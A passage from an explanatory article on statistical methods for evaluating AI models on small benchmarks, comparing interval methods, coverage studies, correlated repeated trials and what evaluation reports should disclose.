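| Wilson | 75% to 98% | 87% to 100% |
| Clopper–Pearson, an exact but cautious method | 74% to 99% | 86% to 100% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 75% to 98% | 87% to 100% |

The normal approximation allows a success rate above 100%, and after a perfect score both it and the bootstrap claim complete certainty.

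Bayesian methods can also give the probability that one model is better than another. With uniform priors and no allowance for pairing, scores of 23 and 20 out of 25 give model A an 88% chance of being better. This figure depends on the prior and measures something different from the p-value of 0.375, although it sounds more persuasive. Bowyer and colleagues acknowledge that the prior is a common objection, but they found that when it did not match the simulated models, their intervals generally covered the true value at least as often as intervals based on the normal distribution.

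Later studies complicate this advice. Arawjo ran simulations for sets of 15 to 100 items and warns against using the bootstrap with fewer than 100 items. For paired pass/fail results, Arawjo prefers the Bonett–Price interval to Bowyer and colleagues' Bayesian method because it is faster and did better in the worst cases. Engineers at the job site Indeed prefer the bootstrap for sets of 100 to 400 inputs with several runs each. They found it about as accurate as the normal approximation, and it also works for statistics that have no simple formula.

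These positions are easier to reconcile once the number of problems and the unit of resampling are clear. The table shows how often nominal 95% intervals contained the true value in tests by different researchers:

| Study | Data | Method | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arawjo | 15 items, one trial | Bootstrap | 69% |
| Arawjo | 15 items, one trial | Wilson | 96% |
| Zhou and colleagues | 99 problems, five trials | Wilson, all trials treated as independent | 60% to 72% |
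| Zhou and colleagues | 99 problems, five trials | Bootstrap of problems | 94% to 95% |
| Zhou and colleagues | 99 problems, five trials | Bootstrap of problems, then trials | 95% to 96% |
| Indeed | 200 inputs, five trials | Bootstrap of inputs | 95% |
| Indeed | 200 inputs, five trials | Bootstrap of inputs, then trials | 99% |
| Qiu | 100 problems from ten templates | Bootstrap of templates | 85% |

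Treating trials as independent caused far more error on these 99 problems than the normal approximation did in Bowyer and colleagues' test with 100. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) found the same kind of error in tests of agents that operate software. Intervals from a bootstrap that resampled only the runs contained the true score 17% of the time. Resampling the tasks and their starting conditions as well raised this to 95%.

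For sets as small as 25 problems, a bootstrap that resamples whole problems probably understates the uncertainty. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) tested interval methods on data with several texts from each person, which has the same structure as several trials on each problem. With 20 people, intervals from a modified bootstrap of people contained the true value 91.7% of the time. Also resampling each person's texts raised this to 94.7%. Coverage stayed near 95% for a Wilson interval adjusted for the correlation between texts from the same person.

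The adjusted Wilson interval is also easy to calculate. It replaces the number of trials with an effective number:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{nk}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

With 25 problems, three trials of each, and a correlation $\rho$ of 0.5 between trials of the same problem, the effective sample size is 37.5. If the model succeeded in 60 of the 75 trials, the interval runs from 65% to 90%, compared with 70% to 87% if all 75 trials were independent. The full adjustment also allows for the small number of problems, which widens the interval slightly. The simpler interval, based on the effective sample size alone, looks like the best simple choice for a pass rate on a small engineering set.

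None of these methods corrects for bias in the grader. Arawjo found that significance tests on raw scores from model graders produced too many false positives even when the graders agreed closely with people.

### The case for small expert-made sets

Good problems take a lot of money or expert labor to produce. Bowyer and colleagues mention a set of 510 labelled legal contracts that cost an estimated $2 million and a mathematics benchmark of about 300 problems that took more than 60 mathematicians to create. Requiring every benchmark to have 1,000 problems would favor generated or simple questions over realistic design work.

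A small set is also enough to show a large effect. When Yang and Wang gave Opus 5 a prompt with a "flawed" status, its rejections rose from 12 of 30 impossible problems to all 30. All 18 changes were toward rejection (McNemar p < 0.00001). A small set can show that a failure is possible, since one impossible beam reported as solved is enough. It gives much weaker evidence that a failure is rare. A model with no failures on 25 problems could still have a failure rate as high as 11%, at one-sided 95% confidence.

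Another argument for a small set is that experts can check every answer, whereas a large set may contain many errors. This matters for strong models, because a few wrong reference solutions can hide the difference between scores of 97% and 99%. But a large set needs many wrong solutions before it becomes as inaccurate as a small one. With the variances used earlier, 25 perfect problems give a standard error of 8 points. Errors in a set of 1,000 problems would have to shift the average by almost 8 points to make it equally inaccurate.

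A small test set can sometimes be used to estimate scores on a large one. *tinyBenchmarks* (2024) used 100 selected questions from MMLU, which has thousands, to estimate models' accuracy on the full test with an average error below 2 percentage points. The selection relies on patterns in earlier models' right and wrong answers, and it can fail for a model that specializes in one domain. A new engineering benchmark has no earlier results to provide these patterns.

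The strongest reason to use a small expert-made set is its relevance. An engineer may learn more about a model from 25 realistic design problems than from 1,000 textbook exercises, especially if experts read every reply. With so few problems, the evaluator has to limit the conclusions to large differences and specific failures, and should not publish a ranking that depends on one or two problems.

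### What a report has to state

According to Arawjo, only 16% of more than 400 published benchmark papers report any statistics, although draft guidance from the US standards agency NIST now asks for confidence intervals. To check a result, readers also need to know whether the evaluator treated repeated trials of a problem as independent problems, which an interval alone does not show.

The most useful thing to publish is a table with the verdict on every trial. For two models, 25 problems and three trials, it has only 150 entries. Readers can use it to recalculate the averages, both variances, the paired comparison and pass^k. They also need to know:

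- how the evaluators chose the problems, how many templates or other sources the problems came from, and which ones the evaluators removed;
- the model version, prompt, settings and date of each trial, and how the evaluators scored missing replies;
- whether the interval applies to these problems or to new ones, and which method produced it;
- how many comparisons the evaluators made, including those they did not publish;
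- who or what graded the replies, with which rubric, and how its verdicts compared with expert labels on a sample of the same replies.

Evaluators should also state which comparisons they planned before seeing any results. Kassis fixed the questions and the main comparisons before the primary runs, and lists every later departure from the plan. This makes it much easier to tell a planned test from a difference someone noticed afterwards among dozens of scores.
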